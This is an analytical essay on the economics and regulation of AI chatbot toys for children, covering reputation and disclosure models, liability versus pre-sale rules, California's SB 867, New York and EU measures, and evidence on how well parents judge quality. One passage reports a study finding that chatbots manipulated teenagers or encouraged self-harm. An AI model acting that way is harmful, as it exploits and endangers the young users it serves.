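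These figures are based on the assumption that parents weigh harm to a child more heavily than its true severity warrants. If harm to a child really is 1.8 times as bad as the same harm to an adult, the efficient level of safety is higher too. Parents would then be giving harm its proper weight, and their care would not make up for any of the harm they miss.

### What a seller loses when parents find out

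Parents who cannot judge a toy before they buy it can still stop buying from its maker later. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 how the threat of losing future sales can keep a seller honest without courts or regulators, and Carl Shapiro developed a related theory in 1983.

Suppose a company sells the same number of toys every season and earns a margin of *m* dollars on each. It can save *g* dollars per toy by cutting safety. If it does, parents find out with probability *d* each season, and once they do, they never buy from it again. The company values a dollar of next season's profit at δ dollars today, where δ is less than 1 because the company would rather have money sooner and may not survive until next season.

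For each toy it sells in a season, an honest company can look forward to later profits worth

δ*m* + δ²*m* + δ³*m* + … = δ*m*/(1 − δ).

Cutting safety for one season earns an extra *g* now and loses all of those profits with probability *d*. The company stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*d* × δ*m*/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*, which means *m* ≥ *g*(1 − δ)/(δ*d*).

In the earlier comparison with used cars, the careless companies saved $20 on each toy. The table shows the margin that would keep a company from doing the same.

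| Chance that parents find out each season | Margin needed when δ = 0.9 | Margin needed when δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.22 | $20.00 |
| 50% | $4.44 | $40.00 |
| 15% | $14.81 | $133.33 |
| 5% | $44.44 | $400.00 |

A company that expects to stay in business and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught needs a margin of only $4.44, which is plausible for a toy that costs $60 to make. If the chance of getting caught falls to 5 percent, the company needs a margin ten times as large.

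However, the margin parents will pay is limited. In the same example, the careful toy was worth $80 to a parent who trusted its maker, but she would pay at most $75 for it because she could come out $5 ahead by buying a careless one for $40. That limits the margin to $15. Even with δ at 0.9, reputation can keep this company honest only if parents have at least about a 15 percent chance each season of discovering that it has cut safety.

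Klein and Leffler argued that competition need not eliminate the margin, because customers who understand the seller's temptation to cheat would distrust a rival's price if it were too low. Companies would compete instead by spending on things like advertising and a brand name, which lose their value if the company cheats. In Shapiro's theory, a newcomer has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until customers learn how good they are. If parents always discovered the truth after one season, a newcomer could charge only $40 for each careful toy in its first season and would lose $20 on it. It would then earn $2.22 per toy in every later season, and those earnings together would be worth exactly $20 at the start. The margin repays the company for building its reputation, and a company that ruins its name has to pay for a new one.

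A company that also sells ordinary toys has more to lose from a scandal. If a scandal would cost it the $4.44 it earns on each talking bear, plus $4 of profit on each of the ten ordinary toys it sells per bear, it would lose $44.44 a season per bear. That would be enough to keep it honest even if its chance of getting caught were only 5 percent. A start-up that sells only the bear would have to earn $44.44 on each one to have as much to lose.

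The condition assumes that careful sellers never get into trouble, but a language model can give an alarming reply even after thorough testing. Suppose parents have a 50 percent chance of abandoning a careless company each season and a 10 percent chance of abandoning a careful one. The margin needed then rises from $4.44 to $10.56, because being careful no longer protects all of the company's future profits. Bad publicity encourages care only to the extent that it hits careless companies more often than careful ones.

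### Why silence should give a seller away

A company with a safe toy can publish its test results rather than wait for parents to find out for themselves. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that such disclosure can force other sellers to reveal what they know too.

In a simple example, four toys are worth $80, $70, $60 and $50 to a fully informed parent, depending on how safe they are. Each company knows the value of its own toy and can prove it at no cost. If all four kept quiet, parents would pay the average, $65. The makers of the $80 and $70 toys would do better by publishing their evidence. Parents would then value the two remaining toys at an average of $55, so the maker of the $60 toy would publish too. Parents would infer from the last maker's silence that its toy was worth $50. No law would have to require disclosure, although something would have to stop companies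 from publishing false evidence.

The process stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose testing and publishing cost $8 per toy. The maker of the $80 toy still publishes, because it keeps $72, which is more than the $65 it would get by staying silent. The average value of the other three is now $60, so the maker of the $70 toy publishes as well and keeps $62. But the maker of the $60 toy would keep only $52 if it published, and it can get $55 by staying silent. Parents then cannot tell the two worst toys apart. For AI toys the cost may be high, because a convincing test has to cover long conversations and the company would have to repeat it after changing the model.

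The argument also depends on parents being suspicious when sellers stay silent. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this kind of suspicion in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number, earning more the more accurate the guess was, while the sender earned more the higher it was. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

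In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld many low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so withholding a low number made sense for them. *Complex Disclosure*, a related experiment by the same economists, required senders to report the truth but let them make the report hard to read. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and receivers made mistakes that benefited the senders.

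Repeated feedback helped the receivers in the laboratory, but a parent may buy one AI toy in several years and never find out whether her guess about it was right. She may also not notice that the seller has withheld information. When Curio refused to tell NBC News which model its toys used, a parent who reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom describe would have assumed the model was unimpressive, but a parent who had never thought to ask about the model would not have drawn that conclusion. Curio may also have had an innocent reason to refuse, such as a confidential contract with a supplier.

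### Who can watch for parents

Parents don't each have to test a toy if someone they trust does it for them. A reviewer can spend days with a toy and share the results with thousands of families. A retailer that sells thousands of products has a reputation to protect and can stop selling a bad toy. However, Amazon removed AI toys only after campaigners had counted them on its site. The owner of a famous brand can refuse to put its name on a toy it doesn't trust.

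Mattel, the maker of Barbie, is the best-known example. Mattel and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2025 (Fortune, *Mattel taps OpenAI to help it design toys, other products*), and Mattel hoped to unveil a first product by the end of that year. In December it confirmed that it would miss that target, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). It also repeated that the first product would be for "older customers and families," since OpenAI's interface for developers supports only users aged 13 and over. Mattel does not appear to have launched anything from the partnership by early December 2026.

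In January 2026 Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced SB 867, wrote to both chief executives to ask what ages the products were for, how the companies would test them and whether regulators could see them before they went on sale (California State Senate, 2026). He also asked Mattel's chief executive, Ynon Kreiz, to confirm a suggestion from a recent interview that the company was not planning an AI Barbie. Zahn (2026) reported in October that Kreiz had left for Paramount, so the decision is now up to his successor, Roger Lynch.

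Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025) credited Mattel with listening to advocates' concerns and urged it to make the delay permanent. Mattel did not give Axios that reason for the delay. Fear for its reputation could explain the decision, especially after months of bad news about other companies' AI toys, but so could a product that wasn't ready.

If reputation was the reason, the case supports the market view less than it first appears to. Mattel protected its name by staying out of the market, while little-known vendors supplied most of the AI toys on Amazon. Families who wanted a talking toy that Christmas could not buy one from Mattel, so its caution did not make the toys they could buy any safer. This resembles Akerlof's market, in which careful sellers leave first. The market view would have better support if a well-known company had sold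 a carefully tested toy and won customers from careless rivals.

### When reputation would be enough

The chance *d* that parents punish a careless seller combines several chances. Suppose testers examine a toy in half of all seasons and find its fault in half of their tests, and the news reaches one in five of the parents who would otherwise have bought it. The seller can then expect to lose 5 percent of its later sales, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. The margin would have to be $44.44 to deter carelessness, well above the $15 that parents in the example would pay. Testing every toy every season would raise the expected loss only to 10 percent. The news would also have to reach about three in ten parents before reputation could deter carelessness.

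Reputation probably works best against unsuitable content, because a tester can provoke a shocking reply, record it and give it to a reporter. If a harm is rarer or harder to see, a careless company could sell toys for years before parents heard about it.

The seller must also expect to still be in business when parents stop buying from it. In the right-hand column of the table, a company that values a dollar of next season's profit at 50 cents needs a $40 margin even if it has a 50% chance of getting caught. A small start-up that is running out of money might value future profit this little, as might a vendor selling toys for a single Christmas. Shapiro's newcomers build a reputation by selling at a loss, so they are reluctant to lose it. A vendor that sells unfamiliar brands online may never have built one. If it can list the same bear under a different name next season and charge the same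 price, it loses almost nothing when parents learn the truth about the bear it sold under the old name.

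## The view that sellers should prove safety before they sell

A vendor that can relist the same toy under a new name has little reason to care what parents think of the old name. The law can still give it a reason to make the toy safe. Courts can make the vendor pay after a child is harmed, or a regulator can bar sales until the vendor shows that the toy is safe. Three US senators favored the second approach in a January 2026 letter to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*, they wanted the law to make manufacturers "mitigate these risks before marketing toys to young children."

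### When rules before a sale work better than lawsuits after it

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the regulator or the seller knows more about the risk, whether the seller could pay for all the harm it might do, how likely the seller is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

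A small importer might sell 5,000 talking bears a year at $99 each and own $200,000 that a court could seize. Suppose its insecure server has a 1 percent chance each year of a breach that would do $1,000 of harm to each family, or $5 million in all. The expected harm is then $50,000 a year. A security firm could remove the risk for $20,000, or $4 a bear, which is less than the harm it would prevent. But the importer compares that $20,000 with the damages it expects to pay, which are at most $2,000 a year because a court could seize only $200,000.

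| What the importer owns | Chance that families sue and win | Expected payment a year | Does it buy the security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to pay for everything | 100% | $50,000 | Yes |
| Enough to pay for everything | 20% | $10,000 | No |
| $200,000 | 100% | $2,000 | No |
| $200,000 | 20% | $400 | No |

Lawyers call a seller that cannot pay damages "judgment-proof," a problem Shavell also covered in a later survey of accident law. The estimate of a one-in-five chance that families sue and win may even be too high, since they would struggle to trace a later scam back to the bear. The small importer is a good candidate for rules before sale because it could not pay the damages and would probably not face a successful suit.

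It is harder to argue that the seller is better placed than a regulator to know whether a toy is safe. The importer knows which language model it rents and whether it paid anyone to test the bear, but it may have no idea how a year of conversation affects a four-year-old. A regulator could hire child psychologists and spread the cost of their research over every toy on the market. The main US toy regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), has no such plans. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Feldman (2026) told toy companies that the CPSC was neither "equipped or authorized to evaluate non-physical hazards" such as emotional harm. He also said the agency had found no evidence of real-world injuries to children from AI in toys. That is some reassurance about burns and cuts, but a system that tracks physical injuries would probably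 miss a child's growing dependence on a bear.

A poorly informed regulator can also require too much spending on safety. If it made the importer spend $80,000 a year to prevent $50,000 of expected harm, families and the importer together would be $30,000 worse off than with no rule.

Courts act only after something has gone wrong, while a rule requiring a safety assessment applies to every toy, including those that would never have hurt anyone. The assessment's cost per toy depends on how many a company sells. A $30,000 assessment adds $6 to the price of each of the importer's 5,000 bears, but only 6 cents per bear for a company that sells 500,000. The importer would have to pay for another assessment if it switched to a different language model. A ban costs much less to run, since an official only has to decide whether a toy contains the forbidden kind of chatbot.

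In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone and that using both is generally better. In the bear example, a rule could require every seller to buy the $20,000 of security, which any regulator can see is worthwhile. A large company with billions to lose would still have to worry about lawsuits, which could lead it to fix problems the regulator didn't know about.

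### Harm that appears late

The campaigners' case rests more on how small children develop than on breaches. Fairplay (2025) warned that AI toys may teach children to trust a company's machine as they would a caregiver, and that the toys crowd out child-led imaginative play. A letter to toy companies on the website of Fairplay (2026) said that children who grow up with simulated friends might find it harder to make and keep real ones. In Fairplay's advisory, the pediatrician Jenny Radesky described young children as "wired to attach." The Canadian Paediatric Society reported in November 2025 that many pediatricians were already seeing more delays in language and social development and feared AI toys could make this worse.

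Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy" and says AI toys often break it. A child playing with an ordinary bear has to invent both sides of the conversation, while a talking bear leaves her only her own side to invent.

If these fears are right, neither lawsuits nor reputation will help much. A child who struggles to make friends at nine cannot show that an AI teddy bear she owned at four was the cause, and by then its maker may have closed. Even if she won a settlement, the money would not undo the harm.

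But these fears are mostly predictions from what psychologists know about play and attachment, and nobody has yet followed children who grew up with AI toys. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (2026) itself calls for more research. Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, objects that children have told secrets to stuffed animals for generations and that developmental researchers consider such attachments ordinary and healthy. Hinduja sees the new danger in what the toy says back. When University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with an AI toy, a three-year-old said "I'm sad," and the toy misheard, called itself a happy little bot and changed the subject. A rule about content could in principle require the maker to fix that fault. But if the attachment itself is harmful, a better reply might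 make things worse by strengthening it.

Uncertainty can be a reason to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed, for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, that an irreversible step should meet a higher standard when better information may arrive later. Suppose AI toys give each child $40 of benefit, and there is a 10 percent chance that they do $300 of lasting harm to every child who uses one. The expected harm is $30 a child, so selling the toys now has an expected net benefit of $10 a child. If a study could first settle whether the toys are harmful, they would be sold only if they were safe, and later children would have a 90 percent chance of the $40 benefit, worth $36 on average. Waiting for the study therefore gains $26 for each later child but loses $10 for each child who goes without in the meantime.

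However, the whole $26 comes from the study. If researchers could do the same study just as quickly while the toys were on sale, a pause would cost $10 a child and gain nothing. Hinduja objects to California's ban on these grounds, arguing that an afternoon in a laboratory cannot show what a year of ordinary use does to a child, so researchers need the toys in homes. Supporters can answer that with a ban in only two states, researchers can still study the toys in homes elsewhere and even compare children in different states. They can also say that if the harm takes five years to appear, studying the toys while they are on sale exposes five years' worth of children before anyone can act.

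### What California's law forbids

California's Senate passed SB 867 by 39 votes to 0. The Assembly passed it by 74 to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The governor signed it on September 10, 2026. Until January 1, 2031, nobody in the state may make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offer one to a retailer. Families that already own one can keep it.

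The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans only products that fit its definitions of both a toy and a companion chatbot. A toy is a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and can meet "a user's social needs, including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions."

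An ordinary smart speaker fits neither definition. It is not made for play, and the law excludes stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A newer speaker that remembers last week's conversation and asks how the spelling test went could lose that exclusion, but it would still be legal as long as it was not a toy. If its maker gave it a dragon's face and advertised it for bedtime games, a court might well decide it was a toy.

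The law excludes a video game's chatbot if it talks only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Even a game character that will discuss anything seems to fall outside the toy ban if the child downloads the game, because a download is not a physical product. The ban leaves out all chatbot apps on tablets for the same reason. It is less clear whether the ban covers a doll that gets its voice from an app on a parent's phone, since its maker could argue that the doll does not "include" the chatbot. But most AI toys rely on distant servers, so if a court applied this argument broadly, the ban would cover almost nothing.

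A bear labeled "16 and over" but advertised for three-year-olds is illegal, because the definition joins its three tests with "or" and marketing to young children meets one of them. An earlier version covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play by children under 18, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). That wording was weaker on this point because it would have given more weight to the maker's stated intention. The change to physical products for children under 16 partly addresses the Civil Justice Association's complaint that the definition was too broad.

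A maker's one attractive way to avoid the law is to delete the bear's memory after each conversation and argue that the bear can no longer sustain a relationship. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because the bear would still have a face, a name and a warm voice. If the courts accept the argument, companies will have a reason to remove a feature that encourages attachment, which is roughly what the campaigners wanted.

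SB 867 is enforced through lawsuits, so it still has some of the weaknesses that Shavell described. Someone injured by a violation can recover legal fees plus the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 minimum is ten times the price of the bear, and a family can claim it without putting a figure on the harm. But the small importer still has only $200,000. The ban also covers shops, which have more. The California Retailers Association asked the legislature to make retailers liable only if they "knowingly" sold a forbidden toy, but the signed text contains no such condition. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 867* (2026) cites a warning that the new lawsuits could impose "potentially significant" costs on the courts.

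### Assessment instead of a ban

SB 867 bars the sale of AI toy bears in California until 2031, even if the seller can prove they are safe. The European Union's Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, is much closer to a rule that sellers must prove safety first. Before selling a toy for children under 14, the maker must assess its hazards, including risks to children's mental health if the toy is connected. The maker must keep the evidence and attach a digital "product passport" that customs officers can check. If official technical standards cover all of the toy's risks, the maker can do the assessment itself. Otherwise an independent body must examine the toy. No settled standard yet covers how an AI bear should talk with a child, so a cautious maker would probably need the outside examination.

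The regulation applies only from August 2030, five months before California's ban ends. Until then, European families depend on a 2009 directive that lawmakers wrote with choking, chemicals and fire in mind.

Maryland considered a similar system, but the bill died in the legislature, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) describes the bill, which would have required manufacturers to assess child safety before selling an AI toy and given those with toys already on the market until January 2027 to comply. It would also have required an automatic "safe mode" for harmful or unknown inputs and banned companies from marketing a toy as an emotional companion. A state panel would have carried out audits, and companies would have faced penalties of up to $50,000 per violation.

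New York chose to ban the sale of AI-enabled children's toys. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the ban on November 24, but it takes effect after 90 days, too late for the holiday season. It covers only toys for children 12 and under, so a company could sell a talking toy for 13-year-olds in Buffalo but not in Los Angeles. This matters for Mattel because its partner OpenAI supports users from 13 up.

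New York's approach also fits the argument for waiting better than California's does, because it includes research, while California's SB 867 orders no study. The New York bill's sponsor wanted a pause "so experts can study the impact on kids," according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*. The March version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9408* (2026), gave state agencies four years to report on the toys' educational value, emotional dependency, parental controls and a dozen other matters. It also let the attorney general seek penalties without proving that anyone had been injured, which avoids the difficulty of tracing harm to a toy.

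| Measure | Children covered | What a seller must do to sell | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 867 | Under 16 | Nothing will suffice until 2031 | In force from January 2027 |
| New York ban | 12 and under | Nothing will suffice for five years | In force from February 2027 |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | Under 14 | Pass a safety assessment | Applies from August 2030 |
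| Maryland bill | Children generally | Pass a safety assessment | Died |
| US Senate bill S. 5171 | Under 13 | Nothing new | Passed committee in August |
| US House bill H.R. 8382 | Users of children's toys and child care articles | Leave out the chatbot | Not law |

The two main bills in Congress differ on whether to restrict sales. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026) would leave sales unrestricted while the National Academies, which advise the government on science, begin a study within six months and two federal agencies take up to two years to write a plan. The House bill would ban the manufacture, import and sale of children's toys with AI chatbots from 180 days after it became law. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026) notes that federal toy standards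 cover hazards such as lead and flammability but not the AI inside a toy. Campaigners are pressing more states to follow California and New York, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

### What earlier rules did to supply

Critics of strict rules worry that companies will stop making things for children. Some evidence supports them. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges that YouTube had collected children's data without parents' consent, in violation of COPPA. From January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalized advertisements on videos made for children and switched off features such as comments. The advertising change cut the creators' income.

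Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues measured the result in *COPPAcalypse?* (2023). They followed 5,066 leading American channels and compared the change in child-directed channels with the change in others, which removes trends common to both. Child-directed channels produced 13 percent less content, and their views fell by 22 percent. Both production and viewing became more concentrated among the biggest channels. The pandemic began soon after the changes, and the comparison removes its effect only if it affected both groups equally.

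Tobias Kircher and Jens Foerderer found something similar in *Ban Targeted Advertising?* (2024), using the same kind of comparison. When Google banned targeted advertising from children's games in its Android app store in 2019, developers released fewer updates with new features. The decline was largest for games from young companies, companies with few other products, and companies that depended on advertising.

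These rules reduced what creators and developers earned from children, while a safety assessment would raise a toymaker's costs. Either change makes the children's market less attractive to producers. The studies counted videos, views and updates but did not measure how much children benefited from greater data privacy, so they cannot show whether a 13 percent fall in output was worthwhile. The finding that applies most readily to toys is that small producers suffer most.

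Requiring safety tests before sale can burden small producers more than large ones, as it did with American toys. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. In 2008 Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which lowered the limits on lead and required companies to have independent laboratories test products for children aged 12 and under. Laboratories charge for each design and material, so testing adds little to the cost of each toy for a company that makes a million plastic trucks, but a woodworker who makes 50 each of 30 different animals may pay more for testing than he earns from selling them. Craft toymakers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to fight the law, and Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys, announced that it would leave the US market.

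In 2011 Congress eased the testing rules slightly for small companies. Those with annual revenue of $1 million or less were excused from some of the outside testing for products they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer a year, but they still needed it for hazards such as lead paint and small parts. The evidence on closures comes from testimony and company announcements, without a comparison group like the ones in the studies of YouTube and Android games, so it is uncertain how many businesses closed because of the law.

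The same exemption would be a problem for AI toys because it would cover sellers that neither reputation nor lawsuits can discipline. The importer with 5,000 bears and $495,000 in sales, for example, would fall under both of the original limits. A small company that rents a language model can also do more harm than a small workshop that carves wooden ducks, because it can expose thousands of children's conversations. If lawmakers want to spare small AI toy companies, subsidizing the assessment would be safer than waiving it.

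Proof of safety also depends on the reliability of the laboratory that does the testing. Feldman said that the CPSC was revoking the accreditation of Chinese laboratories that had issued falsified test reports, and that Chinese goods made up a third of the consumer imports it oversees but more than three-quarters of the violations it finds. A toy bear's conversation is harder to test than its lead content because there is no unit for it comparable to parts per million.

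### Whether good toys disappear with bad ones

Hinduja objects mainly that SB 867 treats careful and careless companies alike. It bans a toy that shows parents every transcript and deletes it after 90 days, just as it bans one with no controls, so for four years California gives companies no reward for making safer toys.

In the earlier "lemons" example, a ban gives up the $20 of value from each careful toy and the $5 from each careless one. It can be justified only if the toys do enough harm of a kind that even a well-informed parent would not have counted, such as slow damage to a child's development.

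An assessment might bring careful toys back to that market. If parents could trust that every toy on sale had passed a sound assessment, they would pay up to $80 for a careful toy that costs $60 to make, and an importer that spent another $6 a bear on the assessment could still cover its costs. The objection about small companies still holds, since one that sold fewer than 1,500 bears could not recover a $30,000 fee from a $20 margin. But requiring proof before sale could make careful toys profitable for larger companies.

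How much children lose under a ban depends on what the toys would have taught them. Common Sense Media found that most parents want AI toys mainly for learning. It tested the toys and concluded that they did not offer the learning benefits parents expect. But children can take in information from technology by preschool age, Lauren Girouard, a researcher at Harvard and the University of Michigan, told PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026).

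Better evidence comes from an experiment by Ying Xu and colleagues, *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement* (2022). They randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from either an adult or a conversational agent, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved the children's understanding, and the benefits of the agent's questions were similar to those of the adult's. But the agent kept to the story. The experiment did not test an artificial friend that chats about anything, and it did not measure the effects of months of use.

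This weakens the claim that SB 867 destroys valuable products. The maker of a toy bear that reads a story, asks what the fox should do next and remembers nothing afterwards would have a good argument that the bear is not a companion chatbot. The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, supported the bill partly because it understood that educational technologies and ordinary interactive toys would stay legal. The bill mainly removes toys that act as friends, which have the weakest evidence of benefit.

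Children may also turn to something worse, such as chatbot apps. Hinduja and Justin Patchin found in a national study that three in five US teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and that nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation or encouragement toward self-harm. SB 867 doesn't cover those apps. But this risk is greatest for a twelve-year-old with a phone, and most AI toys are for younger children. A four-year-old who doesn't get a talking bear is more likely to get an ordinary stuffed bear than a chatbot app.

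Hinduja would prefer enforceable standards, and so would the Cambridge researchers, who called for tests with children before release and labels that tell parents what a toy records. Padilla described his bill as a "pause button" that would give the state time to get protections right, so both sides want standards but disagree about whether the toys should be on sale in the meantime. SB 867 sets no deadline for writing the standards and assigns no agency to write them. If nobody has written them by January 1, 2031, the ban will lapse and the importer can sell the same bear again.

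## Whether parents can tell a safer product from a riskier one

If the importer's bear goes back on the shelf beside a carefully made one, a parent must choose between them. Critics and defenders of the market disagree mainly about how much of the difference in safety she can see. The earlier examples set this perceived share at 0.25 for illustration. A researcher could measure it by asking parents what they would pay for each of two toys, then showing them thorough test results and asking again. If they would pay $5 extra for the safer toy at first and $20 extra after reading the results, the perceived share is 0.25. The recent surveys about AI toys did not include this comparison, so the closest measurements come from child care.

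### What parents notice about child care

Parents choose and pay for child care but are away while it happens, and their child can describe little of the day. In 1993 a team of economists and psychologists studied 400 child care centers in California, Colorado, Connecticut and North Carolina. Trained observers spent a day at each center and scored classrooms from 1 to 7 on things such as meals, naps, toys and how teachers talked with children. Parents answered shortened versions of the same questions. *Can consumers detect lemons?* (Mocan, 2006) compared the two sets of scores for 746 classrooms and 3,490 parents.

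Parents gave their child's classroom an average score of 5.46, and observers gave 4.29. About 67 percent of parents rated the classroom clearly higher than the observers did, and 12 percent rated it clearly lower. Most parents called nearly everything on the observers' list very important, so different priorities don't explain the gap.

However, a parent can overrate every center and still pick the best one. If two centers deserve a 3 and a 5 and she adds two points to each, she still sees the whole difference between them. Mocan found that for about 70 percent of the items, the data were consistent with parents' scores rising one for one with the observers' until they neared the top of the scale. This supports the market's defenders, though it does not prove that parents saw the full difference.

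Mocan also found that parents tried to infer the quality they couldn't see from the features they could, and mostly got it wrong. Some centers received public money on condition that they met higher standards than an ordinary license requires. These centers were better than others, but parents thought they were worse. Parents also took larger groups as a good sign, although group size made no measurable difference, and overlooked the number of staff per child, which did make a difference. Fourteen features of centers and classrooms predicted the aspects of care quality that were hard to observe. Parents with more than a high school education interpreted four of them correctly and two in the wrong direction, and ignored the other eight. Less educated parents interpreted only two correctly.

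Parents' accuracy also varied with how they got their information. Those who dropped in unannounced overrated the classroom by about a quarter of a point more than others did, perhaps because a short visit reassured them. In a second analysis, parents who relied on talking to the teacher or director were less accurate, while those who relied on what their child said or did were more accurate.

*Parents as Child-Care Consumers* (Cryer and Burchinal, 1997) used the same project's answers from 727 parents of infants and toddlers and 2,407 parents of preschoolers. Parents' and observers' ratings differed more on aspects of care that were harder to monitor. In Mocan's averages, however, the gap was smaller for hard-to-observe items (1.1 points) than for easy-to-observe ones (1.3 points). The result may therefore depend on how each analysis grouped the items and handled parents who answered "don't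 know."

Cryer and Burchinal also found that the more parents valued an aspect of care, the more they overrated its quality. Some may have been reluctant to admit on a form that their child lacked something important. But if caring more about a danger makes parents readier to believe their child is safe from it, their concern will make up for less of what they fail to notice than the market's defenders hope.

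Evidence from Louisiana in 2014–15 is more discouraging. About 69 percent of 636 parents, most of whom had low incomes, were very satisfied with their four-year-olds' publicly funded preschools. Class size, opening hours, teachers' education, observers' scores and children's learning gains together explained no more than 5 percent of the variation in satisfaction. Parents' opinions of a teacher's warmth were not detectably related to observers' scores for how teachers treated children. Parents did notice whether a preschool charged fees. However, most parents chose the top answer to every question. Most of the preschools were also free and closely regulated, so there may have been fewer differences for parents to notice.

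Child care prices in the 1993 data are consistent with parents struggling to judge quality. Raising a center from mediocre to good cost only $243 to $324 per child per year, according to *The Market for Child Care* (Mocan, 2002). But *Public and Private Purchasing Practices Drive Quality Down* (Neugebauer, 1995) reported that poor and excellent centers charged nearly the same fees. Accredited centers charged significantly more, which suggests that parents will pay for quality when someone identifies it. *Effects of Public Quality Ratings on Parents Early Childhood Program Preferences* (Weixler, 2020) cites evidence that parents in North Carolina also responded to expert ratings.

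A talking bear is probably harder to judge than a child care center. Parents see the center's staff and rooms twice a day, and the same teacher is usually there the next morning. A toy company can replace the bear's language model overnight. The parents in these studies were also rating centers their children already attended, whereas the perceived share concerns what a parent can tell before buying. The bear is easier to judge in one respect, because it can keep a record of every word.

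### Worry is not the same as judgment

In early December 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,004 parents of children up to age 8. More than eight in ten expressed concern about AI toys collecting their children's personal information, yet 15 percent had already bought one and another 10 percent definitely planned to (Klein, 2026, *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'*).

The British standards body BSI surveyed 1,000 UK parents of children up to 16 for *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026). It found that 75 percent worried that internet-connected AI toys would expose their child to unwanted content or data risks, while 54 percent said they were likely to let their child play with an AI toy unsupervised, so at least 29 percent said both. Half had bought an AI toy or learning device, a category BSI defined broadly enough to include tablets.

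Some of these parents may have decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. Others may be able to act on their worry only by refusing to buy any AI toy. As in the safety model, the company with the safer toy gains nothing from that kind of worry.

Other answers in BSI's survey hint that parents feel unable to judge safety. About 72 percent wanted clearer information on whether products met safety or security requirements, and 91 percent said a recognized safety mark would be important. The second figure may overstate demand for a mark, because BSI sells product testing and certification marks, and few parents would tell a pollster that a safety mark was unimportant. Still, parents who could already identify the safer toys would have less need for a mark.

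In a University of Cambridge study of Curio's Gabbo toy, nearly half of early years practitioners said they didn't know where to find safety information, according to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, from the Childhood Trust, which supported the research, also gives the figure for practitioners. Spichak's account of the study says instead that many parents didn't know where to find this information. The study is therefore weaker evidence about parents than Spichak's account suggests, although parents seem unlikely to know more than people who work with small children.

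The Cambridge researchers filmed the 14 children playing with Gabbo, then interviewed each child and a parent. A parent who sat through one play session would notice some of the toy's faults. It talked over children, mistook parents' voices for the child's, and responded to a three-year-old's imaginary present with "I can't open the present."

In one study of a toy that records children's voices, many parents worried about what it recorded and where the recordings went. When the researchers were choosing a toy to study, they found that many makers' privacy practices were unclear or lacked important details. If specialists who read the policies closely couldn't work out what a company does with the recordings, a parent comparing two boxes in a shop is very unlikely to.

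Even a parent who tries a chatbot herself can get a misleading result. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how language models answer the kinds of questions that children aged 7 to 11 ask. Hints that the speaker was a child raised the models' safety scores by 8.6 to 46.8 percent, and stating the child's age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4 percent. Two toys that use the same model can therefore differ in safety if only one company tells the model the child's age. The parent can't see that instruction, and if she types her test questions as an adult would, she may get less safe answers than her child will.

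### Educational claims and star ratings

Parents who can't judge safety directly may look for features that seem to go with it. In BSI's survey, 69 percent said they would be more likely to buy an AI toy if it had educational content. Sixty percent were happy for their child to use AI for homework, but only 16 percent were happy for the child to talk to it about sex. Labelling a toy as a tutor doesn't limit it to homework, because it will discuss any topic its guardrails allow.

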